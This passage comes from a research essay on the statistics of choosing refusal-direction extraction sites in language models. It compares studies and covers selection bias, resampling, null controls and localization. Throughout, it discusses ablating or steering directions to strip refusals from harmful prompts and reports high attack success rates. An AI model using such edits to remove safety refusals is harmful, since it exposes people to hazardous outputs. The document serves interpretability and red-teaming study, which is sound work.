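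In two other models, the base and instruct directions came from the same layer and position number. For Gemma-2 9B, the sweep chose layer 23 and position -1 for both. Ablating the instruct model's own direction reduced its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 0%, while ablating the base model's direction reduced them only to 87%. For Qwen1.5 0.5B, both directions came from layer 13 and position -1. Ablating the instruct model's own direction reduced refusals from 85% to 4%, and ablating the base model's reduced them to 13%.

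Du and colleagues count both cases as failed transfers, but the Qwen result for ablation looks more like a success. (Addition transferred less well, inducing refusal on 27% of harmless prompts instead of 68%.) Qwen is also the model whose base template most resembles its chat template. Gemma's base template ends in "assistant:", a label its chat template does not use. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but the comparison is worth repeating with identical text for both versions.

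### The same model in different studies

Comparing studies of one model removes differences between models, but the studies still differ in their prompts, edits and selection rules.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how added vectors cause or prevent refusal, and selected their vectors with a modified version of the sweep. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a refusal direction to investigate why models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions that they refuse in open-ended form. Siu and colleagues (2026) considered only position -1 and chose the layer where ablation gave the highest attack success rate.

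The 2026 paper by Siu and colleagues shows its layer sweep as a plot, but the chosen layers can be calculated from its component counts. An intervention at the input of layer $l$ comes after $2l + 1$ components, which are the embedding plus one attention block and one MLP for each earlier layer. In Gemma-2 2B, the study singled out 13 components, or 48.1% of the total, so the total is 27 and $l$ is 13.

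| Model | Study | Position | Layer | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | COSMIC paper | -5 | 11 | Original sweep |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Du and colleagues | -1 | 11 | Original sweep |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Epifantsev and colleagues | -5 | 11 | Peak layer of a direction separating refused from answered prompts |
| Gemma-2 9B | COSMIC paper | -1 | 23 | Original sweep |
| Gemma-2 9B | Du and colleagues | -1 | 23 | Original sweep |
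| Gemma-2 2B | Cheng and colleagues | -1 | 15 | Modified sweep |
| Gemma-2 2B | Siu and colleagues, 2026 | -1 | 13 | Highest attack success rate |
| Qwen3 8B | Cheng and colleagues | -8 | 20 | Modified sweep |
| Qwen3 8B | Epifantsev and colleagues | -1 | 16 | Direction separating refused from answered prompts |
| Qwen3 8B | Yamaguchi and colleagues | average over template | 17 | Judged replies |

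The layer is quite stable when studies use the original sweep with ordinary ablation. Besides the two models in the table, the COSMIC paper repeated the sweep on Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B and found the same sites as Arditi and colleagues. The layer therefore matched across both sweeps for all four models, and the position matched for three.

Two studies of Llama-3.1 8B used the same selection rule and chose the same layer, but one chose the first template token and the other chose the last. The two positions may have had similar scores, so that the studies' different prompts decided between them. Llama-3.1 8B is also easy to confuse with Llama-3 8B, and one replication treats them as the same model. The sweep chose layer 11 for one model and layer 12 for the other, so confusing them can make the difference look like an indexing error.

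Indexing explains only part of the remaining differences. For Gemma-2 2B, layer 13 is numbered by counting layer inputs from 0. Another convention could number the same vector 14 at most, so at least one layer of the gap to 15 is real. For Qwen3 8B, indexing could explain the whole gap between layers 16 and 17, but at most two of the four layers between 16 and 20.

The selection rule is another likely cause. Cheng and colleagues keep the three filters from the original sweep, but measure the bypass score by subtracting the whole vector at its own layer instead of ablating it everywhere. They then combine this score with the induce score. Writing $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, they choose the candidate with the lowest value of

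$$\sigma(\text{bypass}) - \sigma(\text{induce})$$

Two hypothetical candidates show how this can change the choice. To isolate the ranking rule, suppose that both ways of measuring the bypass score give the same number:

| Candidate | Bypass score | Induce score | $\sigma(\text{bypass}) - \sigma(\text{induce})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -10 | 1 | -0.73 |
| B | -5 | 5 | -0.99 |

The original sweep would choose A, which has the lower bypass score, but the modified rule would choose B, because B induces refusal much more reliably and is almost as good at removing it when the scores are converted to probabilities. For the scores reported for Llama-3 70B, the formula gives only -0.53, so the modified rule might well have chosen another site for that model.

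The two studies also used different prompts for Gemma-2 2B. Cheng and colleagues computed the direction from 128 harmful prompts and Siu and colleagues from 256, drawn from overlapping collections. One study scored the first reply token, while the other judged full replies. Because the prompts, the rule and the edit all differed, it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference between layers 13 and 15.

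The Qwen3 8B result is the hardest to interpret. Cheng and colleagues ran the model in non-thinking mode, which adds an empty reasoning block to the end of the prompt. Position -8 is therefore probably the line break after the user's end-of-turn marker, which would make it similar in function to position -5 in Llama-3. The layer 16 result is also less certain than the Llama result. Epifantsev and colleagues found that activations on the test questions had cosines near zero with the Qwen direction, and they call the Qwen results suggestive.

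### Different vectors at one layer

Different vectors can also have similar effects. Cheng and colleagues compared difference-in-means with two methods that learn a vector by training. One trains the vector to make the model likely to write desired replies, and the other trains it to make a desired reply more likely than an undesired one. They trained both vectors at the layer the modified sweep chose.

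The vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but similar effects:

| Model | Method | Attack success rate, harmful prompts | Harmless prompts still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Difference-in-means | 80% | 0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Trained on desired replies | 84% | 3% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Trained on preferences | 80% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Difference-in-means | 85% | 3% |
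| Llama-3.2 3B | Trained on desired replies | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | Trained on preferences | 81% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues also traced which connections between later parts of the network carried each vector's effect. These sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector reproduced most of the effect of another. Different vectors can apparently trigger much the same computation, so a low cosine similarity between two studies' vectors doesn't mean the studies found separate mechanisms.

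Some of this agreement is to be expected, however. Cheng and colleagues trained the other two vectors using compliant replies to harmful prompts, which they produced by steering the model with the difference-in-means vector. The other two vectors were therefore trained partly to reproduce its effects. A comparison using replies from another source would be a stronger test.

These results also apply to adding and subtracting a vector at one layer. By the $1 - c^2$ formula, ablating one of two vectors with a cosine of 0.42 would remove less than a fifth of the other, so vectors that are interchangeable when added might not be when ablated.

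### Resampled prompts and different contrasts

Even at a fixed site, difference-in-means gives a slightly different vector for every sample of prompts. If a study computed the direction twice from separate samples, the expected cosine between the results would be roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2}\left(\frac{V_{+}}{n_{+}} + \frac{V_{-}}{n_{-}}\right)$$

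Here $V_{+}$ and $V_{-}$ are the variances of the harmful and harmless activations, summed over all coordinates, and $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of prompts. The vector is more stable when the groups are far apart, vary little or contain many prompts. If the cosine is 0.75, it should rise to about 0.86 with twice as many prompts and to about 0.92 with four times as many.

Researchers can estimate this stability with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing prompts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the vector each time. For refusal directions, the resulting cosines mostly exceed 0.9. In the early-to-middle layers of the post-trained version of Qwen3 8B, they are 0.7 to 0.8, probably because the two groups are not yet far apart there compared with the variation within each group. Layer 16 of 36 could be one of these layers, in which case noisy vectors may have contributed to the disagreement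 over this model.

A bootstrap somewhat overstates how similar vectors from separate samples would be, because every resample comes from the same prompts. If two resampled vectors have a cosine of 0.75, the expected cosine between vectors from two fresh samples is about 0.67. A bootstrap also doesn't show what would happen with prompts from another dataset.

The choice of contrast (which two groups of prompts to compare) can matter far more than sampling. Joad and colleagues (2026) kept the layer and position fixed and found a cosine of 0.96 between resamples of one contrast, but about 0.10 between different contrasts. Ablating one resampled vector would remove about 92% of another, but only about 1% of a vector from a different contrast. A narrow bootstrap range can therefore mislead researchers into thinking they have found the only refusal direction at that layer and position.

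On Llama-3.1 8B, the COSMIC paper and Epifantsev and colleagues both used position -5 at layer 11, but they compared different sets of prompts. The COSMIC paper compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Epifantsev and colleagues compared prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, all from a safety dataset called BeaverTails, so their contrast should depend less on differences in topic between datasets. The two vectors might be similar or nearly unrelated, and we can't tell which from the matching layer and position.

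Results also depend on the prompts used to test a direction. Epifantsev and colleagues applied their Llama direction to hazardous questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form. Activations on the open-ended versions had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction. When the same questions had lettered answer options, the cosine with the same vector at the same site fell to about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Ablating the direction on the multiple-choice versions left the probabilities of the answer letters essentially unchanged.

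### How close the runners-up come

Whether choosing a different site matters depends largely on how the other candidates performed, but few of these studies give figures for any site except the one chosen. Du et al. and Cheng et al. list one site per model. Arditi et al. plotted the bypass and induce scores of every candidate for Llama-3 8B, one of their 13 models. Siu et al. plotted the attack success rate at every layer in all four of their models, but only for position -1.

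These plots can't show whether equally effective sites give the same vector, which would require the cosines between the vectors. Results are mixed for the few alternative sites with published numbers. In Qwen2.5 72B, sites nine layers apart were about equally effective, but the two alternatives that Wang and colleagues tested in Llama-3.1 8B were much worse than the selected site.

A researcher could fairly easily investigate the disagreement over position in Llama-3.1 8B by computing the layer 11 vectors at positions -5 and -1 from the same prompts, reporting their cosine similarity, and ablating each on the same test set. A high cosine similarity would probably mean that the two studies found nearly the same direction at two tokens. If the similarity were low and both vectors still removed refusal, the model would have at least two effective directions at that layer, and a small difference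 in score would have determined which one the sweep selected.

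## The bias from reporting the best candidate

When a study selects a candidate by a small difference in score, part of that difference is probably luck. A candidate can score well because it is good or because the validation prompts happened to suit it, and picking the top score favours candidates that are both good and lucky. The winner would therefore usually score worse on new prompts. Cawley and Talbot (2010) discuss this selection effect for machine learning in general.

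### Twenty equally good candidates

A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that twenty candidates would each remove refusal on exactly 80% of all the harmful prompts a researcher might use, so none is better than any other. The researcher tests each one on $n$ prompts, and the measured rates vary around 80% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 32 prompts, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points for a candidate whose true rate is 80%. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the researcher would typically report about 93% for such a candidate. This figure assumes the scores follow a normal distribution, and an exact calculation using whole prompts gives 92%. The highest score would average about 87.5% with 100 prompts and about 83% with 512.

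The bias grows with the number of candidates. For Llama-3 8B, the depth limit leaves 130 candidates. If they were all equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score on 32 prompts would be 96% on average.

The original sweep selects the candidate with the lowest bypass score, so that score is biased downwards. Llama-3 8B's selected vector scored -9.7, which is probably somewhat lower than it would score on another 32 prompts.

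### Why neighbouring layers reduce the inflation

Real candidates are not independent. They all face the same prompts, and vectors from neighbouring layers are similar, so a prompt that one candidate handles well is probably easy for the next one too. Luck that all the candidates share raises or lowers every score together and doesn't help any of them win. If each pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the average winning score in the example becomes

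$$0.8 + 1.87\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

| Correlation between scores | Best of 20, 32 prompts | Best of 20, 100 prompts | Best of 20, 512 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 87.5% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 82% | 81% |

In a real grid, the correlation is high between neighbours and lower between distant sites. If the twenty candidates were four blocks of five nearly identical layers, the search would amount to about four independent tries instead of twenty, and the winning score would average 87% on 32 prompts.

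The inflation is also smaller when the candidates differ in true performance, because poor sites are unlikely to be selected. It may be only a few points for a typical refusal sweep.

But a high correlation doesn't make it easier to tell which site is best. If two layers succeed and fail on almost the same prompts, the higher score is barely inflated, but which layer gets it depends on one or two prompts.

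### Fresh prompts correct the effect but not the site

A researcher can remove the bias from the reported effect by testing the chosen candidate on prompts not used to choose it. In the constructed example, the candidate that scored 93% would average 80% on fresh prompts, which is its true score.

The winning layer would still be arbitrary, because each of the twenty candidates had the same chance of winning. A different layer would probably have won on another set of validation prompts. Testing the winner on a thousand fresh prompts would measure its success rate precisely, but would give no information about the other nineteen.

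The choice can also go wrong when one site really is better. Suppose that site A succeeds on 85% of prompts and site B on 80%, with independent scores:

| Validation prompts | Chance that B scores higher than A |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 30% |
| 100 | about 18% |
| 512 | about 2% |

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful validation prompts from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They tested the selected vectors on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench and 159 from the HarmBench test set, after removing any overlap between the training, validation and evaluation prompts. Picking the best candidate therefore does not explain the large drops in refusal they report.

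Their site labels don't have the same protection. "Layer 12, position -5" is the site that did best on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts, and the test results can't show whether layer 11 would have done equally well. The bypass and induce scores they list for each model come from the same validation prompts, so those scores are biased too.

### Choosing the layer on the test set

In their 2026 study of refusal components, Siu and colleagues used 256 prompts for training, 463 for validation and 512 for testing. They write that they chose the layer using attack success rates from the full test set, but also that all their results reflect performance on held-out test prompts. These statements contradict each other for the chosen layer, because the prompts used to choose it were not held out from that choice.

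The effect on the main results is less obvious because they are percentages. The study edits only some of the model's attention and MLP blocks and reports how much of the full effect remains, as a percentage of the success rate at the winning layer. That success rate is the highest of many scores, so it is probably slightly too high, which would make the percentages too low. The bias would then work against the paper's claim that a few components are enough.

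However, the reduced edit uses the same direction and the same test prompts, so it may share some of the luck. Let $f$ be the true success rate of the full edit and $m$ that of the reduced one. If luck adds $\delta$ to the first and a share $\lambda$ of that to the second, the reported fraction is

$$\frac{m + \lambda\delta}{f + \delta}$$

This is lower than the true fraction only if $\lambda$ is smaller than $m/f$. For Gemma-2 2B, the reduced edit succeeded on 78.1% of prompts, which the paper reports as 88.3% of the full effect, so the full edit must have succeeded on about 88.4%. Suppose two points of the full edit's score were luck, which is fairly generous given a standard error of 1.4 points. The true fraction would be 90.4% if the reduced edit shared none of that luck and 88.1% if it shared all of it. The reported figure is therefore either slightly too low or almost exactly right.

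The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference. The study also reports the success rate when it edits every earlier component separately, instead of editing the residual stream at one point. It warns that percentages based on the two denominators are not directly comparable:

| Model | Success rate of the reduced edit | As a share of the best single-layer edit | As a share of editing all components |
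|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 78.1% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.5% | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.4% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 85.9% | 100.5% | 91.8% |

For Mistral, the reduced edit seems to lose nothing by one measure and about 8% by the other. Selecting the layer on the test set probably didn't change any of these figures by that much.

Using all 512 prompts to choose the layer also makes the site label more reliable, because the study could separate good layers from slightly worse ones much better than a sweep with 32 prompts could. However, this left no unused prompts for measuring the effect at the chosen layer.

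### When one method gets more tuning

Comparisons between methods can be biased even if every score comes from fresh prompts. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) proposes rotating activations by an adjustable angle, but only at layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have opposite signs along a chosen direction. Dang and Ngo compared this layer rule with rotating at a random half of the layers, the first half, the second half, and all of them. They found the angle that gave the highest attack success rate under their own rule, then used it for all five rules.

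They describe this as a way to ensure a fair comparison, and it does isolate the choice of layers at that angle. But the best angle may depend on which layers the method rotates. Two hypothetical rules show the problem:

| Layer rule | Success rate at 90° | Success rate at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% |
| B | 85% | 60% |

Tuning the angle for either rule, A or B, puts that rule 25 points ahead of the other. The rules tie if each gets its own best angle.

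Dang and Ngo also ran this comparison on only three models, which they picked because their method had performed strongly on them. Their rule's advantage is likely to be larger on those models than on models chosen without looking at the results.

Their main comparison reports each rotation method at its best angle, and a sweep in steps of 10° gives 36 angles to choose from. Directional ablation has no angle to tune, so the search budgets are unequal. The data description lists 416 harmful prompts for calibration and 104 for evaluation, but no separate set for choosing the angle. If every angle had a true success rate of 80%, the best of 36 independent scores on 104 prompts would be about eight percentage points too high on average. Neighbouring angles give similar results, so the real inflation should be smaller.

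On Llama-3.1 8B, Dang and Ngo report success rates of 77.9% for their method and 32.7% for directional ablation. This 45-point gap is too large to be luck, but much of it might come from weak tuning of the baseline. Their ablated model still refused 53% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% when Du and colleagues ablated the direction chosen by the sweep in the same model. The prompts differed, but the difference in refusals is very large for nominally the same intervention. Some smaller gaps are essentially ties. On Gemma-2 9B, Dang and Ngo's method beat an earlier rotation method by 68.3% to 67.3%, a difference of one prompt out of 104.

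A fairer comparison would test the same number of settings for each method on the same validation prompts, then evaluate each method's best setting on new prompts. This may still favour methods with fewer hyperparameters to tune, so the study should also report how each method's performance changes as more settings are tried.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the results

Changing a filter is another way of searching. Suppose a researcher runs the sweep with a KL limit of 0.1, finds the effect disappointing, tries 0.2 and reports the better result. The grid has the same number of candidates, but the researcher has chosen between the best candidates from two sweeps. If the results that prompted the change came from the test set, the researcher has used the test set for selection.

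COSMIC's median filter was a reasonable change to the rule, made in response to the late surge in Llama-3.1 70B. Results on that model therefore can't serve as independent evidence that the filter works. The natural test is on models that nobody had examined when the rule was written.

Researchers can also rerun the search with different thresholds and publish every result, as Siu and colleagues did for the two thresholds that control how many components their procedure removes. In each of the four models, some other setting had a higher test success rate than the one they used, so they evidently didn't choose their thresholds to maximize that rate. They write that the results stay within about five points of the chosen setting, but their table shows drops of 13 to 20 points in three models under the loosest first-stage threshold. This discrepancy is a good reason to publish the full table.

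### Splitting the prompts three ways

The basic remedy is to use separate prompts for computing, choosing and testing:

1. Compute every candidate vector from the training prompts.
2. Use the validation prompts to choose the site, the strength of the edit and any thresholds.
3. Freeze all of these choices.
4. Measure the result once on the test prompts and report it, even if it is disappointing.

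The last step is the easiest to get wrong. A researcher who dislikes the test result and tries another layer is now using the test set to choose the layer, so it no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied such a procedure to refusal and six other behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For refusal, Raj used 275 examples to compute the vectors, 92 for validation and 91 for testing. Raj first chose the layer by its effect on the validation examples, then chose a steering strength that kept losses on three capability benchmarks within a set limit. Raj never revised these choices because of a failure on the test data.

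Across 109 distinct settings, the average gain in the target behaviour was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the test data, so selection barely inflated the average gain. One likely reason is that Raj scored the probability of one answer against another, which varies less than a yes-or-no result. The capability limit also often prevented the search from taking the setting with the largest gain. These averages cover all seven behaviours, so the result for refusal alone could differ.

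The selection effect was much clearer for the capability limit. Under the strictest version, a setting passed only if the lower end of each benchmark's confidence interval showed a loss of at most one percentage point. Of the 24 nonzero settings that passed on the selection data, 23 still changed the behaviour on new data, but only nine met the capability limit again. Raj notes that some of these failures may be due to the cautious confidence bounds rather than real damage to the model.

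The filters in a refusal sweep could introduce a similar bias. A vector that barely meets the KL limit, as Llama-2 13B's did, may have passed partly by luck, so researchers should also measure its KL score on fresh prompts.

A three-way split still tests the effect only at the chosen site. Raj's procedure selected layer 13 for refusal in three of the four models, so the test data for those models measure how well steering works at layer 13, but not whether layer 12 or 14 would have worked as well.

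Researchers who have no fresh prompts left can correct the winning candidate's score statistically. "Inference on Winners", by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, gives methods for adjusting the estimate and its confidence interval to account for the selection. Harmful prompts are easy to obtain, though, so a new test set will usually be simpler and easier to explain.

### Repeating the whole selection

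To find out how stable the site is, a researcher can repeat the selection on resampled prompts:

1. Draw new training and validation sets from the original ones, keeping their sizes and allowing repeats, but never mixing the two.
2. Recompute every candidate vector and every score.
3. Apply all the filters again, including any that remove prompts.
4. Record the winning site.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and count the wins for each site, layer and position.

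Step 3 matters because a fixed shortlist would hide some of the instability. A candidate that barely passed the KL limit in the original search may fail it in many resamples.

The counts should be added up in more than one way. Suppose that 1,000 repetitions gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Site | Wins |
|---|---|
| Layer 12, position -5 | 430 |
| Layer 11, position -5 | 310 |
| Layer 11, position -1 | 200 |
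| All other sites | 60 |

The site that wins most often is at layer 12, but layer 11 wins more often across all positions, 510 times to 430. Position -5 wins 740 times. A fair summary of this study is that the best layer is 11 or 12 and the best position is probably -5.

A win count measures how much the selection depends on the prompts, not the probability that a site is truly the best. Two equally good sites will split the wins, and a slightly better site can take most of them even if its effect is not noticeably larger.

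One full search for Llama-3 8B takes 15,360 short runs, so repeating it 100 times would take about 1.5 million. A study can reduce the compute by keeping the original vectors and resampling only the validation prompts. If it has saved each candidate's score on each prompt, it needs no new runs and can just average the saved scores again. This leaves out the uncertainty from the training prompts, but any study could do it with some extra storage.

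Siu and colleagues ran a related check on how ties affected their search for components. At 55 to 73% of the steps, at least two components were practically tied for removal, with success rates differing by up to 0.005, or about two of the 463 validation prompts. When they broke the ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version for a given model, and the rest varied. Test success rates varied by at most 2.8 points. The choice of components was therefore less stable than their effect, and the same could easily be true of layers.

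### A set of sites that could be the best

A study can report every site that the data can't distinguish from the best, rather than only the best one. This requires comparing sites prompt by prompt. Suppose that site A succeeds on 88 of 100 prompts and site B on 84. The evidence for A is strongest if the two sites disagree on only four prompts and A succeeds on all four. Even then, if neither site were better, there would still be a one in eight chance that the same site succeeded on all four, so the evidence that A is better is weak.

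With more than two sites, separate comparisons aren't enough, because the largest of many gaps will look impressive by chance. Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set deals with this by removing sites one at a time. A version for refusal directions would work like this:

1. Start with all the candidates that passed the filters, and save each one's score on each validation prompt.
2. Find how far each site's average falls short of the average for all the remaining sites, relative to the uncertainty in that gap.
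3. Resample the prompts to estimate how large the biggest shortfall would be by chance if all the remaining sites were equally good.
4. If the observed shortfall is larger than 95% of the resampled ones, remove the worst site and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop, and report all the sites that remain.

For step 3, the researcher has to subtract each site's observed gap before resampling, so that the simulated sites are equal on average. Every site must also use the same resampled prompts, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring sites.

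The resulting set should contain the best site, as judged by the study's score, about 95% of the time or more. With few prompts the set may cover half the network, which would be useful because it would show that the data can't support a more specific claim. There isn't enough evidence to rule out the sites in the set, but that doesn't mean they are equally good.

### Putting null directions through the same search

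A search can also make useless directions look slightly useful. Suppose that random directions remove refusal on 5% of prompts, whichever site they come from. If 20 independent random directions are tested on 32 prompts, the best one will remove refusal on about 13% of them on average. A real direction should be compared with that 13%, because it was also selected by a search.

Raj compared each of the 109 frozen settings with 20 directions from each of three groups of controls:

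| Type of control | Settings where the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same length | 96% |
| Random, with the same disruption to unrelated prompts | 84% |
| Computed from shuffled labels | 72% |

The controls had an average effect close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real directions. This is strong evidence that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model arbitrarily.

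The shuffled labels were the hardest to beat, probably because a shuffled direction still comes from the same activations. By chance, it will point partly along or partly against the real direction. The effects cancel on average, but a single shuffled direction can have a sizeable one.

However, Raj tested the controls only at sites already chosen for the real directions. That shows whether the real direction is better than a control at a given site, but not how well a control would have done with its own search. To include the search, a refusal study could:

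1. Shuffle the harmful and harmless labels among the training prompts.
2. Compute a vector at every site from the shuffled groups.
3. Run the full selection, with the same validation prompts, filters and thresholds.
4. Measure the winner on the same test prompts as the real direction.
5. Repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled winner does at least as well as the real one.

If $k$ of $B$ shuffled winners do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.01 with 99. If none of the candidates in a shuffled search pass the filters, the study should still count that search and record that it found nothing.

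Shuffled labels are an even stricter control for ablation than for addition. Ablating a vector has the same effect as ablating its opposite, so a shuffled direction that points partly against the real one will still remove some of it. The effects of shuffled directions on refusal therefore won't cancel out, and the best shuffled candidate may, on average, reduce refusal noticeably. Including random directions in the comparison would show how much of that reduction comes from this overlap.

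## Whether the best extraction site shows where refusal happens

The search for the best extraction site doesn't test localization claims, which are claims that the model represents or decides refusal at particular layers or positions. Suppose layer 12 scores best in nearly every resample, and its vector works well on fresh prompts and outperforms every shuffled one. Those results wouldn't show that the model decides whether to refuse at layer 12.

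*Refusal Steering* (2025) found its highest correlation with refusal confidence (0.835) at layer 42 of Qwen3-Next-80B and takes this as confirmation that "refusal mechanisms operate primarily in the upper transformer layers". But earlier layers may have already determined whether the model refuses, with layer 42 only carrying the result.

*EmoRSS* (2026), which studies emotional wording that makes models refuse too much, trains a classifier at every layer to distinguish refused requests from answered ones. It calls the layer with the best classifier "refusal-sensitive" and describes this step as localizing the refusal layer. A layer where a classifier easily detects refusal is a reasonable place to measure it, but the refusal may be computed in a different layer.

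### What the sweep varies

The original sweep ablates every candidate vector at all layers and token positions, so differences in bypass scores come from the vectors, not from where the intervention is made. Layer 12 ranks first because the averages recorded there gave the most useful vector.

For example, suppose that a model writes its refusal signal along the first axis at layers 5 to 10 and uses that signal at layer 20. The second axis holds a difference in topic between the two groups of prompts:

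| Layer | Difference of means | Cosine with the refusal signal | Share of the signal that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 50% |
| 12 | (4, 1) | 0.97 | 94% |
| 20 | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 64% |

The sweep would choose layer 12 because the signal there is largest relative to the difference in topic, even though layer 12 neither writes nor uses the signal in this model.

The induce score has a different problem. The sweep adds each vector at its own layer, so the extraction site and the intervention site change together. Siu and colleagues did the same with removal in their 2026 component study, where they subtracted each vector only at the layer it came from. These invented success rates show what that can hide:

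| Source of the vector | Removed at layer 8 only | Removed at layer 12 only | Removed at layer 20 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Layer 12 | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Layer 20 | 5% | 20% | 60% |

Researchers who removed each vector only at its own layer would get 5%, 30% and 60%, and would choose layer 20. If they removed each vector everywhere, they would probably choose the one from layer 12. The full table shows that the best vector comes from layer 12 and that the best place to remove it is layer 20.

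For one token position in Llama-3 8B, the full table would have 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells. With 32 prompts per cell, filling it would take 32,768 short runs, about twice as many as the original sweep.

### Giving every layer its own vector

The 2026 replication on Llama-3.1 8B compared one vector with many. Its author computed a difference-in-means vector at each of the 32 layers, always from the end-of-turn marker, using 297 harmful prompts that the model refused and 297 harmless ones. The author then tried three kinds of ablation on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench:

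| What the author ablated | Attack success rate | Refusal score | Refusal probability at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's vector, at every layer | 97% | -3.67 | 0.02 |
| Each layer's own vector, at that layer | 97% | -0.98 | 0.27 |
| Each layer's own vector, except at layer 12 | 98% | -0.96 | 0.28 |

The author concludes that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The last row shows that refusal can fall even when layer 12's vector isn't used. It is much weaker evidence on whether layer 12 matters for refusing, because the model still lost a refusal direction at the other 31 layers. Vectors from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the ablation at layer 11 had probably already removed most of what layer 12 would have received. The ablation at layer 13 then removed most of what layer 12 added. Skipping a wide band of layers would have been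 a harder test.

The results don't establish redundancy either. All three ablations remove the direction at layer 20, so they would all work even if the model used it only there.

The success rates are too close to 100% to rank the methods, but the refusal scores differ. Layer 12's vector made a refusal opening much less likely than the 32 separate vectors did. That may be because the vectors from very early and very late layers are poor estimates of whatever the model uses. But the author picked layer 12 because it did best in an earlier sweep, and didn't try applying any other layer's vector everywhere. The vector from layer 11 or 14 might have scored just as well.

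This was a course project on one model, and it scored replies by phrase matching. It shows that refusal can be removed effectively without the top-ranked vector, but it can't show how refusal is distributed across the model's layers.

### Ablating only some of the layers

A more direct test keeps the vector fixed and varies the layers at which it is ablated. In a forum discussion of the original work, a researcher described such an experiment on Qwen 1.8B, which has 24 layers. The researcher ablated the refusal direction at every layer from a given starting layer to the last, and repeated this for each starting layer.

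Ablating the direction before about layer 14 made little difference, as did ablating it after about layer 17. Ablating it only at layers 14 to 17 was roughly as effective as ablating it everywhere, which is evidence that the model uses the direction in those layers. The range includes layer 15, which the sweep had chosen as the extraction site for this model, so the best extraction site can coincide with where the model uses the direction.

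The width of the range is less certain. Another participant, who worked with Qwen and Qwen2.5 models, saw only a small effect from ablating one to three layers around the extraction layer and had to ablate seven or more to match the effect of ablating every layer. Both results are informal, and neither participant reported a sample size.

Even a clear range of layers shows only where removing this particular vector matters, and the decision to refuse could involve other layers too. Earlier layers may encode the request's harmfulness along another direction, which layers 14 to 17 then convert into the refusal direction. Later layers may do further work on a result that no longer lies along the refusal direction.

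Token positions also need to be tested separately, because these experiments ablated the direction at all of them. A study could ablate it only at the user's words, only at the template tokens, or only at the reply. The important layers may differ between positions. One forum participant found usable directions at different layers for different post-instruction tokens, and each worked when ablated at the layers around the one it came from.

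*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a cruder intervention that switches off all of a single layer's attention. On 16 refused prompts, doing this to layer 0 lowered refusal from 100% to 69%. Only 69% of the replies were coherent, so the drop probably reflects general damage. Switching off attention in any other one of the 40 layers left refusal near 100%.

Such results can easily mislead. In the same paper, switching off a whole layer's attention in Qwen2.5 1.5B left refusal at 100%, which could have meant that the intervention wasn't running. Switching off the first layer's attention brought phrase-matched refusals to zero, but the model then wrote garbage, even in reply to harmless prompts. Interpreting these experiments therefore requires checking that the intervention ran when refusal doesn't change, and that the replies still make sense when refusal drops.

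### The strongest case for localization

Siu and colleagues' component study has the best evidence that refusal depends on some parts of the network more than others. Instead of removing the direction from the residual stream at one layer, they removed it from the output of individual attention blocks and MLPs before that output joined the stream. They started with every component before the chosen layer and dropped them in two stages:

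1. Drop the component that matters least for removing the direction from harmful prompts, and repeat for as long as the edit keeps 95% of its effect on the activations.
2. Drop the component whose loss lowers the attack success rate least, and stop when the next removal would cost more than five percentage points.

The remaining components made up 28 to 48% of the total, and editing them alone kept 88 to 101% of the effect of the single-layer edit. The study then tested the components it had dropped:

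| Model | Components kept | Attention layers kept | MLP layers kept | Success rate when editing only the dropped components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 13 of 27 | 4, 6, 9, 10, 11 | 4, 6–12 | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 9, 13 | 4, 6–13 | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 8, 11 | 9–16 | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 6, 12, 14–18 | 34.6% |

In every model, the dropped components outnumbered the kept ones but had much less effect, so the components are not interchangeable. No extraction sweep could have shown this. The results for Mistral and especially Qwen suggest that these models also carry some of the refusal signal elsewhere.

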